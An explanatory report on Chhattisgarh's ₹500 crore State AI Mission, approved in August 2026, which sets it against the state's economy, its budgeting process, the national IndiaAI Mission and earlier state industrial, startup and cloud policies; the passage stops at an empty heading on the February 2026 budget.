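# Chhattisgarh's ₹500 crore AI Mission

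## Background: the state, the money and what a cabinet approval does

On 5 August 2026 the cabinet of Chhattisgarh, a state in central India, approved the Chhattisgarh State AI Mission, on which the state plans to spend ₹500 crore (about 52.5 million US dollars) over five years. Chief Minister Vishnu Deo Sai chaired the meeting and his deputy, Arun Sao, announced the decision to reporters, Outlook Business reported. The money is meant to pay for AI training, laboratories, help for startups and new public services. The state has aligned the programme with the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI programme.

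In ordinary usage, an AI data lab is a teaching room with computers, software and courses in data work and basic AI, usually in a college or training institute. A centre of excellence is a publicly backed unit, often inside a university, for applied research, advanced training and startup support in one field. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip on which developers train and run most AI models. A startup is a young company trying to grow quickly on a new product or service. According to Outlook Business, Sao's announcement included numbers for the labs, centres and startups but no definitions. A target of 300 "AI startups" is much easier to reach if a company that only buys a chatbot from a supplier counts as one.

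### The state

India formed Chhattisgarh from part of Madhya Pradesh in November 2000. The state covers 135,192 square kilometres, slightly more than Greece. In *Macro and Fiscal Landscape of the State of Chhattisgarh* (2025), NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, put the 2023 population at 30.2 million, a projection because the last full census was in 2011. Only 27.1% of the population lives in towns, compared with 35.1% nationally, and the state's population density is about half the national figure.

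In the 2011 census, 30.6% of Chhattisgarh's population belonged to the Scheduled Tribes, the constitution's category for indigenous communities entitled to special protection. Forest covers about 41% of the land. Most of the forest lies in the Bastar and Surguja divisions, where Maoist insurgents, known as Naxalites, have long been active. Sruti Halder, in a policy update for the Impact and Policy Research Institute, regards getting public services to scattered forest settlements as a central problem of governing the state. In a speech on 21 August 2026, the chief minister said that security in Bastar had improved and that 421 closed schools had reopened (Prokerala, *Chhattisgarh CM Vishnu Deo Sai eyes 5,000 startups by 2030*, 2026).

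Chhattisgarh had 22 million mobile subscriptions and only 0.33 million fixed lines in June 2025, according to telecoms regulator figures published by IBEF, a body that promotes Indian business abroad. Most residents who use a new digital service will therefore do so by mobile phone.

Chhattisgarh's economy depends on its minerals. Industry makes up 46.59% of the state's output, services 32.77% and agriculture 20.64%, based on the state's Economic Survey as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Chhattisgarh's GSDP to hit Rs 6.31 lakh crore in FY26, report says*. "Industry" here includes mining, construction and power supply as well as factories, according to Outlook Business' *Chhattisgarh's GSDP Pegged to Grow by 8.11% in 2025-26*. The state mined 204.95 million tonnes of coal in 2024-25, India's Ministry of Coal reports. That was 19.57% of the national total, and only Odisha and Jharkhand mined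 more. The coal feeds power stations, many of them around the town of Korba, and IBEF lists Chhattisgarh among the few Indian states with surplus electricity. Steel is the other major industry, and Sai told an industry summit that the state wants to raise its steelmaking capacity from 28 million to 45 million tons, according to NBM&CW's *Chhattisgarh Reaffirms Commitment to Green Industrial Growth* (2026).

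NITI Aayog's figures for 2022-23 show 62.6% of the state's workers in farming, forestry and fishing, and 7.6% in manufacturing. Agriculture yields only about a fifth of the state's output. Output per head was about ₹2.03 lakh in 2025-26, some 19% below the Indian average, according to estimates in *Chhattisgarh Budget Analysis 2026-27* (2026) by PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi non-profit that follows the work of India's legislatures. Enrolment in higher education is also below the national average, which matters because much of the mission's teaching is planned for colleges.

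The government has its offices in Nava Raipur, a planned city near Raipur, the older capital. Planners sanctioned its layout in 2008. Business Standard reported that by 2015 it was the administrative capital but still lacked much of what would attract residents. It now covers 237 square kilometres, and Sai expects a semiconductor plant and a data centre park to make it a technology hub, according to The Pioneer's *Nava Raipur for smart tech tourism semiconductors*. The data centre park is separate from the Mission and has an estimated cost of ₹1,000 crore, twice the Mission's outlay.

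Sai belongs to the Bharatiya Janata Party, which also leads the central government, and has been chief minister since December 2023. He presents AI as part of a wider effort to move the state's economy beyond minerals. His August speech also included a goal of 5,000 startups by 2030 and seed funding of up to ₹10 lakh for new entrepreneurs.

### The money

Indian budgets use lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so ₹10 lakh is 1 million rupees and ₹500 crore is 5 billion. The two combine for very large sums, so a lakh crore is 1 trillion. Commas follow the same system, so ₹1,72,000 crore in an Indian document means 172,000 crore, or 1.72 trillion rupees.

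₹500 crore was worth between $52.5 million and $52.6 million on 5 August, the day of the cabinet's decision. The Pioneer's *Rupee gains 13 paise against US dollar* (2026) gives a provisional close of 95.15 rupees to the dollar for that day, while the paper's report the next day, *Rupee falls 16 paise to close at 95.24 against US dollar* (2026), puts the close at 95.08. By 20 August the rate was 95.70, according to Business Standard's *INR seen supported by dollar weakness and positive equities* (2026), and the sum was worth $52.2 million.

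₹500 crore is a modest amount for a state of this size, about ₹166 ($1.74) per resident over five years. Spread evenly, it is ₹100 crore a year, roughly 0.06% of the ₹1,72,000 crore that the state plans to spend in 2026-27. The Mission could fail completely without hurting the state's finances. Its success will depend a good deal on whether it can use colleges, staff and computing already paid for from other budgets.

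### What Indian governments mean by a "mission"

The word "mission" has no single legal definition. It usually means a programme with a fixed life, a stated sum of money and numerical targets, often with its own committee or office to coordinate departments that would otherwise work separately. Central governments have used the label for very large programmes, such as the Jal Jeevan Mission, which brings piped water to rural homes. According to Halder's tabulation, Chhattisgarh's 2026-27 budget allots ₹3,950 crore to the state's share of that programme, nearly eight times what the AI Mission is to receive over five years.

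The state's recent missions look much alike. Halder counts five in the February 2026 budget, for AI, tourism, sport, infrastructure and startups, each promised at least ₹100 crore a year for five years. The AI Mission's ₹500 crore is exactly that minimum over five years. On 9 September the cabinet also approved the startup mission, again at ₹500 crore over five years. It is to have 100 "emerging technology laboratories" and five industry excellence centres, according to The Pioneer's *Chhattisgarh cabinet approves Rs 500 crore startup mission, export policy* (2026). The AI Mission has 100 data labs and five centres of excellence. The similarity suggests that at least some of these numbers came from a shared template rather than an assessment of what the state needs. It also raises the question of whether the two sets of labs will share buildings, equipment or teachers.

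### From announcement to expenditure

The public usually first hears of a state programme in the budget speech. Finance Minister O.P. Choudhary presented Chhattisgarh's 2026-27 budget to the state assembly on 24 February 2026. The speech announces what the government intends to do, but the assembly must authorise the spending by voting on each department's request for funds and then passing an appropriation act. Under India's constitution, a state government may not draw on its main account without such an act. The sum in the act is larger than the headline budget because it includes items such as loan repayments. Chhattisgarh Top News' *After 'GYAN' and 'GATI' Now 'SANKALP' Budget in Chhattisgarh* (2026) reports an appropriation of ₹1,87,500 crore and net spending of ₹1,72,000 crore.

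The assembly votes money for one financial year at a time, from April to March, and any spending authority a department has not used by the end of the year lapses. The five-year outlay is therefore a plan that depends on annual votes, not a fund of ₹500 crore that the Mission can draw on. The present assembly's term ends around the close of 2028, about halfway through the Mission, so the government formed after the next election will propose the later instalments.

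A cabinet can approve a scheme before or after the legislature first votes money for it. Here the budget came in February and the approval in August, more than four months into the financial year. In between, officials had to turn a scheme name and a budget figure into a proposal that ministers could accept.

After approval, the responsible department writes guidelines that set out who may apply, what the money may buy and which other funds may go into the same project. At the August meeting, for example, the cabinet changed the guidelines of a scheme for village roads. It allowed concrete roads and drains in lanes inside villages, dropped a rule that earthwork under the national rural jobs programme must come first, and opened the scheme to loans from NABARD, the national bank for farming and rural development. Such rules determine which villages get a road, and the Mission's guidelines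 will determine which colleges get a lab and which firms get support.

Next, the finance department releases the money, generally in instalments. At the same meeting, the cabinet adopted a "single nodal agency" model for schemes that the state itself funds, copied from the central government's model for schemes it shares with the states. Under the central model, each state names one agency with one bank account for each scheme, and lower-level offices draw on that account as they pay their bills. This is meant to stop money from sitting idle in dozens of local accounts while the books show it as spent. The ₹500 crore Mission seems to fall under the new model because it is the state's own programme.

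For anything it must buy or build, a department then estimates the cost, invites bids, signs a contract, checks the work and pays. On 5 August the cabinet also approved a digital system for the Public Works Department that links project approval, estimates, procurement, the measurement of finished work, bill payment, accounting and quality checks. A delay at any of these steps can hold up a lab. Training courses and grants to startups need no building work, but they still need a supplier or a list of recipients, and someone to certify that the training took place.

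Chhattisgarh's spending can fall far behind its plans. Indian budgets give a budget estimate before the year begins, a revised estimate towards its end, and an actual figure once the accounts close. For 2025-26 the state budgeted ₹26,341 crore for capital outlay, which is spending that creates assets such as roads and buildings. The revised estimate was ₹16,300 crore, 38% less by PRS Legislative Research's calculation, and in water supply and sanitation the shortfall was 82%. Day-to-day spending, such as salaries and subsidies, came out 1% above the budget. If the Mission follows this pattern, its labs and centres are more likely to run late than its training courses. This is only a guess from the totals, since computer rooms are far simpler to build than water systems.

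The last step is an audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, who examines the state's accounts and reports to the assembly. These reports arrive late. The one on Chhattisgarh's finances for 2023-24 belongs to the auditor's 2025 series, and at the same pace a report covering the Mission's first year would appear in 2028. That report would cover the finances of the state as a whole. The auditor examines a small programme in detail only if he or she selects it, so for the first years the public will depend mostly on the government's own count of labs opened and people trained.

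### What the approval settled

The cabinet passed seven proposals that day, including the Mission, according to IANS's *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Approves Rs 500 Cr AI Mission, BEML Plant* (2026). The approval made the Mission official policy, fixed its length and total cost, and set targets for it. Officials could then start on the rules and purchasing with the cabinet's authority. The cabinet can still revise the programme, as it did with the village roads.

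Sao announced a single total, and the report of his remarks gives no breakdown between training, labs, startups and public services, so nobody outside the government can work out what the state expects to pay for one lab or one trained student. After a cabinet approval, the department and a steering committee of senior officials under the chief secretary, the state's top civil servant, still have to choose suppliers, write a syllabus and select startups. The committee did not meet until November, according to Apna Chhattisgarh's *छत्तीसगढ़ एआई मिशन की प्रथम बैठक संपन्न* ("First meeting of the Chhattisgarh AI Mission concludes", 2026).

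The decision also does not regulate AI. Sao's description of it includes no duties for companies that build or sell AI systems, no banned uses and no penalties. Binding rules of that kind would need a law from the state assembly or the national parliament, or new rules under an existing law. The Mission may still affect how people in Chhattisgarh encounter AI, because the state plans to build more than 50 AI-based public services and will have to decide what they may do, what data they may use and who is responsible for their mistakes. It will make those decisions as a buyer and user of the technology, through guidelines and contracts.

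## The national IndiaAI Mission, 2024 to 2026

The IndiaAI Mission is the central government's programme to make AI cheaper to build and use in India. The union cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, nearly 21 times Chhattisgarh's ₹500 crore. IndiaAI, a unit of the Digital India Corporation, runs the mission. The corporation is a company that belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY).

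The approval notice on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, lists seven components. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to parliament's upper house, gives the sum planned for each.

| Component | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share | What it offers, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | Subsidised GPU time for startups, researchers and public bodies |
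| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | Support for companies and institutes that build Indian AI models |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% | Non-personal data and existing models for startups and researchers |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% | Competitions and pilot projects for teams that solve a public body's problem |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% | Fellowships for university students, data labs for trainees in smaller cities |
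| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | Capital and support for technically ambitious AI startups |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | Projects on testing AI systems and reducing their bias |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% | Administration |

Most of the money in these lines reaches a state through the firms, colleges and public bodies there that win support, and none of the lines is a general grant to state governments. A state with few strong applicants may therefore get little. The main exceptions are the data labs and the AI centres of excellence, which the central government allots state by state.

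### Shared computing

Most of the GPUs belong to private companies. The government invites firms to bid an hourly price for each type of chip, admits the successful bidders to a supplier panel, and subsidises rentals by approved users. The ministry opened the first call in August 2024 and had 19 bidders by the end of November. Ten companies joined in the first round with 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s, and four more followed in the second, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The suppliers include Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, which belong to two of India's largest business groups, and smaller data centre firms.

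The cabinet had planned for 10,000 GPUs. The pool had reached 38,000 by December 2025, according to *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a paper from the government's Press Information Bureau. On 17 February 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced at an AI summit in New Delhi that 20,000 more would arrive in the coming weeks, and a Press Information Bureau note in Hindi gave an expected total of more than 58,000. IANS (2026) reports a count of 38,231 from a minister's reply of 25 March.

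The March figure is the last firm count, and there is little sign that the 20,000 GPUs arrived. Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), an August opinion piece in The Pioneer, still puts the pool at a little over 38,000. In October an official told Business Standard that a bidding round "will onboard 10,000 new GPUs".

Users pay about ₹65 (68 US cents) per GPU hour. The suppliers' average rate was ₹115.85, or ₹150 for higher-precision chips, according to a February 2025 reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house. The subsidy therefore covers roughly ₹50 of an average hour. A college that rented eight GPUs for 100 hours, which can be enough to adapt a small existing model to a local task, would pay about ₹52,000.

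A startup or college applies with a specific project. If IndiaAI approves it, the mission sanctions GPU hours, which the companies on the panel supply. IANS reports that 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026 came from government bodies, 46 from startups and small firms, 30 from early-stage startups and 27 from academics. By August, IndiaAI had approved 237 projects, sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU hours and had 15 suppliers, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The ministry has also ordered a large computing system of its own for a government data centre in Delhi.

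The total of 93.18 lakh hours is surprisingly small, since all 38,231 GPUs running around the clock would reach it in about ten days. Actual use is probably higher, because the count seems to leave out large allotments to companies that train models. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank in Bengaluru, puts the compute subsidy at over ₹1,100 crore, more than 85% of it for Indian generative models. At the suppliers' full average price, 93.18 lakh hours would cost only about ₹108 crore. The ₹1,100 crore must include money promised but not yet paid, although Takshashila describes it as disbursed, because it is more than the whole programme had spent by then.

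Even so, demand is weak. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October. The government now plans to encourage suppliers to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. In the round for 10,000 new GPUs, it also intends to buy five years of GPU time itself and allocate it as applications arrive. Buying all the time on 10,000 GPUs for five years, at ₹115 per GPU-hour, would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the entire compute allocation. The government must therefore be planning to buy only part of the time, pay much less, or use money from outside the original budget.

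This is fairly good news for Chhattisgarh. The national GPUs are unlikely to run out for a firm or college in Raipur, which is more likely to lack people who can design a project that needs them.

### Models, datasets and public applications

The Innovation Centre, which newer government documents call the foundation models pillar, supports Indian teams that build large general models or smaller ones for a single field. It received more than 500 proposals and had chosen 20 by the summer of 2026, twelve for large models and eight for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. ANI lists several models already launched, including a speech model from Gnani.AI and two models from the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A state government is more likely to use such models than to build one.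 Systems that speak Indian languages would help people who read little or no English use public services.

The datasets platform, AIKosh, offers data and models from government and other sources. In December 2025 it had over 5,500 datasets, 251 models and 11,000 registered users, but only 26,000 downloads, according to the Press Information Bureau. That is two to three downloads per user.

Application development is the component closest to Chhattisgarh's plan for 50 AI-based public services. A ministry, state department or public agency describes a problem, IndiaAI runs a competition, and the best teams build and test a solution with the agency. The first challenge, in August 2024, drew 900 applications in areas such as health, farming and governance. Thirty advanced to pilot projects, and five teams' solutions were later chosen for national use, according to *IndiaAI Mission*, a page on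 the government information portal Vikaspedia. By August 2026, eleven such competitions had produced 62 prototypes and 20 solutions in use at public institutions.

States can take part directly. Andhra Pradesh's Real Time Governance Society, a state agency, is a partner in one competition on problems from the state's departments. Another competition, with the Geological Survey of India, asked teams to use AI to find mineral deposits, which is of obvious interest to Chhattisgarh. Chhattisgarh may struggle to reach its target of more than 50 services in five years. The national programme, with ₹689 crore for this component alone, had 20 solutions in use after nearly two and a half years.

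### FutureSkills and the data labs

FutureSkills pays for fellowships and teaching labs. The government plans to support 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. By mid-2026, according to Vikaspedia, the government had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions, about 5% of the planned total.

The national labs are the model, at least in name, for Chhattisgarh's 100 data labs. The national plan is for 570. Of these, 27 are at centres of the National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology (NIELIT), a training body under the IT ministry, and 543 are to go into industrial training institutes (ITIs) and polytechnics in every state and union territory, according to Skill Reporter's *543 AI Labs To Be Established in ITIs and Polytechnics*. ITIs teach trades such as welding and electrical work, mostly to school leavers, and polytechnics award engineering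 diplomas.

The NIELIT labs offer four courses, according to NIELIT's *India AI Labs*. One teaches data annotation, which means labelling text, images or sound so that a model can learn from them. Another teaches data curation, which means cleaning and organising data. Both use the programming language Python. The other two courses introduce AI and data science. All four are entry-level, and AI systems increasingly do annotation themselves.

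NIELIT plans to train 10,800 people in its 27 labs over three years, or 400 per lab. The central government offers up to ₹68.98 lakh per lab for the same period (Bose, *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities*, 2025). If that covers the full cost, each trainee costs about ₹17,000. At the same cost per lab, Chhattisgarh's 100 labs would cost about ₹69 crore. Labs in ITIs and polytechnics use existing institutes, so the host presumably provides the building. If the institute is government-run, the state usually pays for it.

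Progress has been slow outside NIELIT. The official target for 2025-26 was 80 labs, according to *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget*, by CeRAI, a research centre on responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. By December 2025, 31 had opened and states had put forward 174 institutes as hosts. On 22 July 2026 Vaishnaw told parliament that 27 labs were in place, ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports. This figure is lower than December's probably because it covers only the labs at NIELIT. A week later a junior minister told the lower house that the government had approved all 543 labs outside NIELIT, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

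### Startup financing and safety research

Startup financing has the third-largest allocation, but by December 2024 the ministry was still consulting on how to support firms at each stage of growth. The target for 2025-26 was to finance 25 startups. One scheme began in March 2025 and helps ten Indian startups enter the European market, in partnership with the Paris startup campus Station F and the business school HEC Paris. Chhattisgarh hopes to support more than 300 startups with a small fraction of the money.

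Part of the mission's startup financing component now pays for buildings, equipment and staff at AI centres of excellence. The central government has approved 58 centres across the states and union territories, and by August 2026 work had begun on 22 of them, in 13 states and territories. Kerala's two centres come under this component, at ₹20 crore each, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Kerala to host two AI CoE under India AI Mission* (2026). If the others cost the same, all 58 will take ₹1,160 crore, about 60% of the component's money. Startups may benefit from a nearby centre, but this spending does not give them capital.

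The name "centre of excellence" also covers institutions of very different sizes. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* reports that in 2025 the central government announced one national AI centre of excellence for education, with an outlay of ₹500 crore. Chhattisgarh's entire Mission has the same budget and includes five centres, so they will have to be much closer in size to Kerala's.

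The mission allots 0.2% of its outlay to safe and trusted AI. This money funds 13 projects on subjects such as bias, privacy and algorithm auditing. One of the first eight projects, on reducing bias in healthcare AI, went to the National Institute of Technology in Raipur. The government is also setting up an IndiaAI Safety Institute for research and testing.

### Budgets and spending

The national programme has spent far less than its outlay suggests. The figures below, in crores of rupees, combine Takshashila's table with the 2024-25 estimates from Outlook Business.

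| Financial year | First budget | Revised estimate | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000 | 800 | due in 2027 |
| 2026-27 | 1,000 | due in 2027 | due in 2028 |

In its first full year, the programme spent 3.5% of that year's original budget. Even if the ministry spent all of the ₹800 crore for 2025–26 and spends all of the ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, the total by March 2027 will be ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the outlay, three years into the five-year budget. To spend the rest by March 2029, the ministry would have to spend almost ₹4,300 crore a year.

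The way the programme pays for computing partly explains this. Private suppliers bought the GPUs, so the number of GPUs could rise to 38,000 while the government spent very little. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said in TelecomLive's *MeitY seeks proposals for establishing AI centres in states* that most of the fund is for computing and that "we are releasing funds as we go along". When few people use the GPUs, the government spends little. The payment method doesn't explain the delays in labs and startup support, which depend on officials writing rules and approving applicants.

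Sahdev thinks the money is going to the wrong place. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without public help and that chips are nearly worthless after about eight years, while India's real advantage is data in its many languages. The allocations support his point about priorities, since computing gets almost 23 times as much as the datasets platform. But he writes as if the government had bought the chips, when they have private owners who have so far carried most of the risk that they will lose value. If the government buys five years of GPU time in advance, it will take on much of that risk, and Sahdev's objection will be harder to answer.

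The mission's second phase is overdue. In January 2026 Vaishnaw said the first phase would end in five to six months and a larger one would follow, according to Athrady's *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*. At the February summit he said the second phase would concentrate on research, wider use of AI and more shared computing, Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers* reports. By early December there was no sign of cabinet approval, and the budget is unknown. The national programme to which Chhattisgarh has tied its own may therefore change substantially before the state's first labs open.

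### What "aligned" can mean for Chhattisgarh

Deputy Chief Minister Sao said the state's Mission was "aligned with the Government of India's IndiaAI Mission", Outlook Business reported, but that statement alone creates no obligations for either government.

Alignment could mean shared funding. In many Indian schemes the central government and the states split the cost in a fixed ratio, and Kerala is setting up its two AI centres with IndiaAI. There is no public record of a similar arrangement for Chhattisgarh's Mission, and the ₹500 crore appears to be the state's own money.

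It could also mean using the national GPUs and datasets. Firms and colleges anywhere in India can apply for these, so a startup in Raipur could have done so before the state had a Mission. The state could still help by advising applicants or paying their share of the hourly price. The national totals group computing projects by type of user, so they do not show whether anyone in Chhattisgarh has had GPU time.

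A state can also host national labs and centres. Uttar Pradesh has named a department and a state company to carry out the IndiaAI Mission there. It plans 65 national data labs and had approved 49 of them by January 2026, in addition to three already set up (Press Information Bureau, 2026). Gujarat is to have 37 labs and two AI centres, Free Press Journal's *IndiaAI Mission Gives Gujarat Massive AI Boost* reports, and Tamil Nadu 18 labs and two centres.

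Chhattisgarh's share is not clear. None of the 27 NIELIT labs on the ministry's 2024 list is in the state. It should receive some of the 543 others, because they are meant for every state and territory. It will probably also receive at least one of the 58 centres, since India has only 36 states and territories. If so, the state will need to specify in its guidelines whether a lab funded by the central government counts towards its own target of 100. Counting such labs would make the target easier to reach without giving residents more than the national programme was already meant to provide.

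The public record clearly supports only the weakest meaning, that the two programmes have similar aims. Both plan data labs, centres of excellence, training and help for startups. Beyond that, the documented links are small. The Raipur institute's research project dates from 2024 and came from a national selection. Digital India, a central government programme, reports that it held an awareness workshop on 29 January 2026 at the International Institute of Information Technology in Naya Raipur, where the head of CHiPS, the state's IT agency, urged students to use AI in startups.

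## AI policy in Chhattisgarh up to the February 2026 budget

Until 2026 Chhattisgarh treated AI mainly as an industry to attract. Its industrial policy for 2019-24 listed robotics and AI businesses among those to promote, along with biofuel plants and makers of herbal medicine, according to *MSME Policy* (2021), a summary by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI). The policy that replaced it in late 2024 committed far more money to attracting AI businesses.

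### The Industrial Development Policy 2024-30

Chief Minister Sai launched the new policy on 14 November 2024. It applies to projects from 1 November 2024 to 31 March 2030. *Industrial Development Policy 2024-30*, an English guide from the state's industries department, sets out the terms.

The best terms are for large companies in "AI, Robotics and Computing", a category that includes GPU businesses. A company is large if it invests more than ₹50 crore in plant and machinery. For its main benefit, it can choose either a refund of the state's part of the goods and services tax for 12 years, up to the full amount it has invested, or a grant worth 50% of the investment. The maximum grant is ₹90 crore, ₹230 crore or ₹450 crore, depending on the size of the project. The state pays the grant in six equal yearly instalments, starting after commercial production begins. New companies in this category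 also pay no electricity duty for 12 years.

The tax refund covers only goods and services sold within Chhattisgarh. A company that rents computing to customers in Mumbai or Bengaluru would get little from it, so most large AI investors would presumably take the grant. One grant at the ₹450 crore limit would equal 90% of the state's planned spending on the entire Mission.

Data centres have their own package, a 35% grant capped at ₹300 crore. A data centre full of GPUs could plausibly claim under either heading. A cabinet sub-committee under the chief minister can also approve special terms for the largest projects.

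Smaller firms get less support. An AI business that needs hardware must invest at least ₹1 crore in plant and machinery to count as a priority industry. Those that qualify can get a grant of 35% to 45% of their investment, up to ₹8 crore for a medium-sized firm in the areas with the highest incentives. Around the start of 2026, the cabinet extended wage-linked incentives to small and medium AI companies that create more than 50 jobs, according to The Hitavada's *Cabinet amends State's Industrial Development Policy 2024-30*.

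To receive these incentives, companies must hire state residents for all permanent unskilled jobs, at least 70% of skilled jobs and at least 40% of managerial ones. An AI company may struggle to meet the skilled quota in a state where college enrolment is below the national average. The state therefore had a reason to pay for AI training well before it announced the Mission.

The policy also defines a startup, and the Mission could use that definition for its target of 300. A firm must have a certificate from the central government's industry department and be no more than ten years old. Its turnover must not have exceeded ₹25 crore in any year if it manufactures, or ₹10 crore if it sells services. It must also work on something new or improve an existing technology or process. This last condition would exclude some firms that only resell a chatbot, but the guide has no separate test for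 an AI startup.

### The data centre park at Nava Raipur

The state's best-known AI project is a data centre park in Nava Raipur. RackBank, an Indian data centre company, is its builder and operator. Sai laid the foundation stone at the launch ceremony in May 2025, according to W.Media's *RackBank launches AI Data Center Park in Chhattisgarh*. Many reports said that he had inaugurated the park, which suggests a finished building, but TelecomTalk's *RackBank Inaugurates Rs 1,000-Crore AI Data Centre Park in Raipur, Chhattisgarh* describes a park still to be built, in four phases.

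The site covers 13.5 acres (5.5 hectares). Reports differ on whether it includes or adjoins a 2.7-hectare special economic zone, where companies get tax and customs concessions. The state government expected about 500 direct and 1,500 indirect jobs.

Reports differ more widely on the size of the project. Evertiq's *RackBank inaugurates $118 million AI data centre park in Raipur* (2025) reports a first-phase capacity of 5 megawatts and a planned expansion to 150 megawatts. A company statement in The Tribune's *Chhattisgarh's first AI datacentre park inaugurated by CM Vishnu Deo Sai* describes an 80-megawatt facility that could house one lakh GPUs, with an initial investment of ₹1,000 crore rising to ₹3,000 crore within five years. BigInfo's *RackBank lays foundation for country's first AI data centre park* puts the investment at ₹2,000 crore.

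One lakh (100,000) GPUs would be more than two and a half times the national pool of 38,231. The number is best read as a measure of floor space, since neither the money nor the electricity would be enough for that many GPUs. ₹1,000 crore works out to ₹1 lakh per GPU (about $1,180 at the exchange rate Evertiq used), and the chips that companies use to train large models cost at least ten times as much. Eighty megawatts would give each GPU 800 watts, but an Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts before counting the rest of the server and the cooling. At 800 watts per GPU, a first phase of 5 megawatts could power about 6,250.

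The launch reports do not state whether the park's funding is private or public. Evertiq calls the park RackBank's, and TelecomTalk reports that the company plans to raise the investment to ₹3,000 crore, which suggests private money. But the state's exhibition stall at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 presented the park as one of the state's achievements, with a "proposed investment" of about ₹1,000 crore. Indian Masterminds' *Chhattisgarh Unveils ₹1,000 Crore AI Data Center Park at AI Impact Summit* names neither the builder nor the source of the funds. RackBank and its lenders probably pay for the park, and the state supports it with incentives.

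If RackBank invested ₹1,000 crore and qualified for the usual grants, it could receive up to ₹300 crore under the policy's data centre package or ₹450 crore under its AI and computing package. The ₹150 crore difference is more than the Mission's average yearly budget. No public record shows what the company has applied for or received. Under the policy's normal rules, it would get no capital grant until the park was in commercial operation.

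In February 2026, nine months after the ceremony, Indian Masterminds still described the park as "being developed". None of these reports gives the number of GPUs in use. Until a report does, the Mission's planners would be unwise to rely on the park for computing, especially since startups and colleges can already rent subsidised GPUs through the national programme.

### Startups and cloud services

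On 4 February 2026, less than three weeks before the budget, the cabinet approved a startup policy and a policy on where the government keeps its software and data.

*Chhattisgarh state policy*, a page from the central government's Startup India programme, lists an innovation and entrepreneurship policy from 2019. The IT agency CHiPS was in charge of the policy, which included interest-free loans of up to ₹50 lakh for firms in the state incubator, a centre that gives young companies workspace and advice. The state was therefore not quite right when it said, according to Siidiquie's *Chhattisgarh Startups to Receive Major Boost*, that it had never had a dedicated startup policy, only provisions inside its industrial policies. It said this had hurt its place in a national ranking of states.

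The Innovation and Startup Promotion Policy 2025-30 is more generous than the startup package of 2024. The main terms, as Siidiquie reports them, are:

| Support | Terms |
|---|---|
| Seed funding | Up to ₹10 lakh to build a first working product |
| Capital fund | ₹100 crore, invested through private funds registered with India's market regulator |
| Credit risk fund | ₹50 crore to guarantee bank loans of up to ₹1 crore without collateral |
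| Interest subsidy | Up to 75% of the interest for five years, with a limit of ₹50 lakh |
| Job subsidy | Up to ₹6,000 a month per woman and ₹5,000 per man, for startups with more than 10 permanent jobs |
| Events | Half the cost of attending startup events in India or abroad |

Only startups that the state recognises can apply. The policy also relaxes the government's purchasing rules for them. This may matter more to an AI startup than the seed money, because young firms often lack the turnover or past contracts that public tenders require. If the Mission's planned public services go out to tender, local startups will have a better chance of winning work.

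The state already had a way to fund AI startups before the AI Mission. Seed grants of ₹10 lakh for 300 firms would cost ₹30 crore, which the state could fund through its startup policy. Under the 2024 package, a startup that took benefits could not take similar ones from another state scheme. If that rule still applies, the Mission will have to offer something else, such as computing time, data or a first government customer. Otherwise it may simply count firms that the startup policy already supports.

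The policy's target of supporting more than 5,000 startups in five years, reported in NDTV's *Chhattisgarh Pushes Startups, Boosts Youth Jobs*, looks very ambitious. It requires an average of 1,000 a year, while The Hitavada's *AI start ups double up in State in one year* reported in April 2026 that around 100 new startups were expected in the state that year. The article also reported that the number of AI startups had doubled in a year, and that about half of them build applications while the rest work on infrastructure and models. Food processing accounted for around 40% of registered startups. At 100 new startups a year in all fields, the Mission could reach 300 new AI firms in five years only if 60% of all new startups worked on AI. It can reach that number more easily by including existing companies or attracting firms from other states.

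Under the Cloud First policy, all state departments, public companies and autonomous bodies must now buy cloud services (storage and computing rented over the internet) from providers approved by the central government, or use secure data centres in India. They are to move low-priority systems and archives to the cloud by 2027-28 and high-priority services by 2029-30, and build all new applications for the cloud, according to Oneindia's *Cabinet Meeting Chaired by CM Vishnu Deo Sai Approves Key Policy Decisions*.

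These rules will affect the Mission's AI services because they are new applications. A department would probably break the policy if it sent residents' records to an AI model on a server abroad. It could use a foreign company's model if an approved provider ran it in India, or an Indian model supported by the national programme. Because of the deadlines, many services will also be changing systems just as the Mission tries to add AI to them. Departments could save money by doing both at once, but a delay in moving a database would then delay the AI service that relies on it.

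At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a scheme for mobile towers in settlements without coverage, especially in areas affected by the Maoist insurgency. Residents there could not use the Mission's services on their phones without a signal.

### The budget of 24 February 2026

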